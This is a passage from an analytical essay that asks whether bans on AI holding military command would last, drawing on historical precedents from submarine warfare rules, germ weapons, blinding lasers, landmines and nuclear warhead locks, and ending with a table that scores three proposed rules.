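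A state can still bind itself without relying on its rival. If China published a one-sentence rule forbidding software to give orders to real units, foreigners couldn't verify that China followed it. But Chinese officers would know which orders they might question, and any later change to the rule would be visible. The United States could likewise write down which headquarters decisions humans must make and let the Government Accountability Office (GAO) check compliance. The danger in both cases is that others would treat the promise as proof of compliance and stop preparing for an enemy who breaks it.

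## What do earlier military bans suggest about whether these will last?

No rule on AI in command has a long record. The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, Biden and Xi made the Lima statement in 2024, and nobody has produced a text, or even a date, for China's reported ban. If a state had secretly broken one of these rules, outsiders might not learn of it for decades. Older military bans have existed long enough to show that some held and others collapsed, and archives and defectors have revealed what several governments were doing while the bans were in force.

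### Submarines and merchant ships

In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships when attacking merchant ships. Under Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before moving the people on board to a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea and weather allowed. Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but this article had no time limit. It provided for no inspectors, but it hardly needed them because survivors could report violations.

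The rule took away the submarine's main advantage, concealment. A submarine on the surface is easy to ram or shell, and it has no room for another ship's crew. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how similar rules broke down in the First World War. German submarines at first fired warning shots, searched ships and made sure the crews were safe. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made giving a warning more dangerous. In 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler told his navy to obey the rules, but that restraint didn't last either.

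The United States dropped the rule faster. Less than five hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarine commanders had trained under Article 22. Many believed that if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, the enemy could hunt them down as criminals, according to Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision. Their superiors had already planned the change. On November 27 Stark had told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, that he would authorize it as soon as war began, as HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* recounts. (Holwitt thinks Hart gave his own order before Stark's arrived, and Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct* repeats this. HistoryNet checked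 the original message form and disagrees.)

The United States had changed its policy and broken a treaty with one short message, and it faced almost no consequences. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found Karl Dönitz, who had led Germany's submarine force, guilty of violating the submarine rule but did not count the violations in his sentence. The judgment, which the history site PHDN reproduces, cites a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It also cites Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific.

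A rule that humans must command would also take away an AI commander's main advantage, its speed, because it would have to wait for a person. A government could likewise obey the rule for years with the order to drop it already drafted. Switching could be easier than it was for the US Navy, whose crews had trained for different rules, because software can be built from the start to work with or without a human in command.

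### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germ weapons. A British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated left out both, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

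The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the program as by far the largest and most sophisticated ever, and says it continued under Russia at least into the 1990s. From 1949 to 1988, the Soviet Union also falsely accused the United States of using germ weapons, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress.

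The program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian research, but foreign governments didn't know how large it was. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The fullest evidence came from a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, later recalled that when he delivered the program's written denial to a deputy foreign minister, the deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

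The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for a ban on AI command. It drew a fairly clear line and nearly every major power joined it, but the Soviet Union was able to cheat for about two decades because nobody had the right to inspect. An AI commander would be easier to hide, since it needs neither fermenters nor a large staff and can't leak a disease. The Soviet case also shows that suspicion can undermine a ban that the other side is keeping. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet program, and some of his colleagues assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

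### Blinding lasers

A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections, but it did affect at least one real product, a laser that could damage eyes, which the Chinese arms company Norinco was marketing in 1995. Scharre and Lamberth consider the protocol one of the most successful bans, and they think it worked because armies had to give up little. It still allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind someone temporarily, and these are a good substitute because temporary blindness is enough to stop a soldier from aiming.

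China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would probably last for the same reason, since it asks armies to give up almost nothing.

The laser protocol is a better model for how to word a rule. It defines the weapon by its purpose rather than its power or wavelength, so engineers can't get around the ban by slightly changing the device. By contrast, the 1899 Hague ban on poison gas covered only projectiles that spread it, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters. A rule against AI command would similarly last longer if it specified who must decide on an order rather than which kinds of program may not. The drawback is that outsiders can measure a laser's power more easily than they can establish its purpose.

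### Landmines and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines outright. Members must destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land within ten and report on their progress. There are no routine inspections, but campaigners track compliance in an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that, by the *Monitor*'s 2026 count, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

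After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Polish government complained in its withdrawal notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Russia had never accepted the ban, so Poland was objecting to a lack of reciprocity.

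Poland complied with the mine ban while it was a member, declaring a stock of 16,957 mines and destroying them all by April 2016 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Poland*). Destroying a stock makes reversing a ban slow and expensive, and Finland now plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, *Finland's plan for one million landmines threatens civilians*, 2026). Still, the Polish prime minister said in February that his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). A state that gave up an AI commander would have even less to rebuild, because it could keep a copy of the system.

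Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect only after six months, or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends. A member that expects a war therefore has to leave early, which gives its neighbours some warning. Ukraine was already at war and couldn't leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this, and *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine had used mines (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). Ukraine thus broke a rule that still bound it, whereas Poland had openly withdrawn in the way the treaty permits.

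Most members stayed in the treaty, which had 166 before five left and has 162 now that Lebanon has joined. But few of them border Russia, and Norway is the main country on or near Russia's border that has stayed. The member count therefore exaggerates how well the ban survives when a state thinks it needs the weapon.

A state can drop a rule it has set only for itself, as the United States has twice done with landmines. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The first Trump administration removed the limit, as Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* explains, and Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 a Department of War (2025) memo, signed by Hegseth, removed it again with immediate effect and let regional commanders approve the use of mines. The memo kept a requirement that mines destroy themselves within 30 days, a minor burden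 for the army. It also ordered a new policy within 90 days, the same deadline that Trump later set for the directive on autonomous weapons.

American forces' use of anti-personnel mines changed much less than American policy did. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* reports that the United States had issued seven landmine policies since 1996, but that its forces had used only one anti-personnel mine since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. Commanders may have disliked the weapon, or they may not have needed it in the wars they fought. If they didn't need it, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do in a war where they did.

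### Locks on nuclear warheads

Civilian control of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for a rule about command, because it concerns who may give an order. In 1946 Congress put American nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian agency. Over the next decade and a half custody passed to the military, and President Eisenhower secretly authorized some commanders to use the weapons if an attack had cut them off from Washington. By 1960 allied pilots in Europe were on alert with planes carrying American bombs, often with only an American sentry to stop them from taking off.

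In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A warhead with such a lock can't explode until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. Peter Feaver's history *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes two conflicting demands, that the weapon always work when the president orders its use and that it never work otherwise. Many officers cared more about the first. They feared that a lock might jam or a code might arrive too late, and some saw the locks as a sign of distrust.

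The armed forces won delays and exemptions rather than openly refusing. The Navy argued that a submarine might not receive a code underwater, and its missile submarines had no such locks until the 1990s, though several officers on board had to act together to launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the missiles' launch codes set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force followed the rule in form only, because the locks were installed but launch crews knew the code.

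Even so, civilian control lasted. As far as the public record shows, no American officer has used a nuclear weapon without authorization, and later presidents extended the locks to more weapons. Unlike a treaty, this rule had an enforcer who benefited from it, the president, who could inspect the weapons, dismiss officers who disobeyed and pay for better locks.

An army could build something similar for conventional orders by having its units accept only those digitally signed with a human officer's key. This would stop a program from issuing orders by itself, though it wouldn't show whether the officer had read them. An officer could also defeat the safeguard by leaving the key card in the machine all night, which would be the equivalent of the eight zeros.

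### Why some limits last

In the Second World War, Germany and Britain never used poison gas against each other's cities, but they stopped trying to avoid bombing each other's civilians after a German navigation error. On the night of August 24, 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler promised to destroy British cities.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can't negotiate can still agree on a line if it is simple enough for both to recognize, such as "no gas". Keeping to "bomb only military targets" depends on distance, accuracy and luck. Leaders could also control gas by keeping it in central stores, while any bomber crew could make the mistake that ended the restraint on bombing. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" isn't as clear as "no gas", because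 AI has so many uses and people disagree about what counts as AI. Software in headquarters resembles bombing because all sides already use it in part, and an enemy can't tell a program's error from a commander's decision.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude from some 900 years of such cases that whether a limit lasts depends first on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. A limit is also more likely to last if the line is clear, if armies can realistically obey it, if each state can see whether others do, and if few states need to agree. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) had already named horror, usefulness and the number of states as the main factors. Scharre and Lamberth think it makes little difference whether a limit is legally binding. They argue that states hold back in war mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Nazi Germany,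 for example, murdered vast numbers of people with gas but never used it against a power that could retaliate.

Statistical studies partly support this. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) compared opponents' conduct in twentieth-century interstate wars on matters such as prisoners, gas and attacks at sea. Each side tended to behave as the other did, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. So law seems to help somewhat more than Scharre and Lamberth allow, by making clear what the two sides expect of each other. But *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, found no sign that states that had joined treaties protecting civilians killed fewer of them.

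High compliance also doesn't always mean that an agreement has changed what states do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most agreements because most require little more than the states would have done anyway. The laser ban fits this description well, and some promises about AI may too.

Formal inspections are uncommon outside nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, only two other major arms agreements since 1945 have required verification, those on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. Other limits lasted without it, usually because violations were visible or brought little benefit. Violations of a ban on AI command would be hard to see, and a state can't respond in kind to a violation it never sees. If AI commanders turn out to be good, violations would also be worth committing.

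### A ruler's own motive

Leaders sometimes limit a weapon because it threatens their own position, not only because they fear an enemy. Scharre and Lamberth describe two such attempts. In 1097 and 1139, popes banned the crossbow in wars between Christians, probably because it let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight. The ban failed completely. Crossbows were common within decades, since a king who obeyed would have lost to one who didn't.

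Japan's rulers had more success restricting guns. After Tokugawa Ieyasu unified the country in 1603, his government moved the gunsmiths to one city and paid them whether they worked or not. It ordered a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years. At that rate, a century of orders would yield at most 15,000 small guns for about half a million samurai. The arrangement lasted some 250 years, until American warships arrived in 1853, when Japan had only antique cannon to defend its coast.

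The popes had no control over the kings who were fighting, while the Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. A ruler's wish to keep power can therefore sustain a ban for a very long time, but mainly when the ruler has no dangerous enemy, whereas China and the United States each have one.

The argument still has some force for AI, because a leader who lets a program decide whether to go to war gives up a ruler's most important power. Xi, whose Party insists on commanding the army, has as strong a reason to refuse this as an American president.

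The same motive protects generals much less. To a leader who fears a coup, a program that always obeys may look safer than an ambitious officer, and it can't conspire with other programs unless someone has given it the ability. The leader would want to keep machines out of the top position but might welcome them in lower ones. A ban that rests on the ruler's interest is therefore likely to hold for decisions about war and peace but weaken for the command of brigades and battalions.

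### Three rules against the same conditions

These comparisons have limits. Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and historians write more about bans that failed dramatically or succeeded surprisingly than about rules that armies routinely kept. A submarine in 1941 had roughly the abilities its navy expected, while AI may improve a great deal while a single rule is in force. Most of the older limits were treaties on weapons, but the AI rules are largely promises states have made to themselves about how they will make decisions. The landmine policies suggest that such promises are easy to drop, though the warhead locks suggest that they can last for generations if the person in charge benefits.

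The table scores three rules on five conditions. A score of 2 means the condition helps the rule last, 1 means the effect is mixed, and 0 means the condition works against the rule. The scores are rough judgments.

| Condition | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | No AI holding command | Human judgment over the use of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying costs little military advantage | 2: forces that survive a first strike can wait for a human order | 1: little now, but more if AI commanders become better than people | 1: little as the US rule stands, much if a person had to approve every attack despite jamming |
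| The line is clear | 2: a person gives the order or doesn't | 1: it's clear who holds authority, but not when advice becomes an order | 0: "appropriate" has no fixed meaning |
| Reciprocity supports it | 2: a rival's automatic launcher is no good reason to build one | 0: a state can't answer a violation that it can't see, and suspicion is enough to make it cheat | 1: armies notice how enemy drones behave and can respond in kind |
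| Others can check it | 0: launch procedures are secret | 0: one software setting separates advice from command | 1: captured drones and attack records provide some evidence |
| It protects the leader's power | 2: launch is the leader's gravest decision | 1: it does at the top, but obedient machines may appeal to a leader who distrusts generals | 0: a leader loses nothing when a drone chooses which tank to hit |
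| Total out of 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The total gives every condition equal weight, although some matter more than others. Military value probably matters most, since the submarine rule failed even though violations were easy to see. Counting the first row twice would change the scores to 10, 4 and 4 out of 12 and leave the order the same.

The nuclear ban scores well even though nobody can check it. It's weakest where leaders fear a surprise attack, as the builders of Perimeter did. It would also score lower on the first row for a state with few warheads and no submarines at sea.

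The other two rules have the same total but would probably fail in different ways. A standard as loose as "appropriate" judgment is hard to break, so it could stay in force for decades while people do less and less of the judging. The ban on AI command is more like the submarine rule. It's easy to keep in peacetime, but it would be the greatest military disadvantage in the first days of a war against an equal, when a government could drop it with one message. If AI commanders were by then beating good human generals in realistic exercises, planners would probably already have drafted that message, and the ban's score on military cost would fall to 0.
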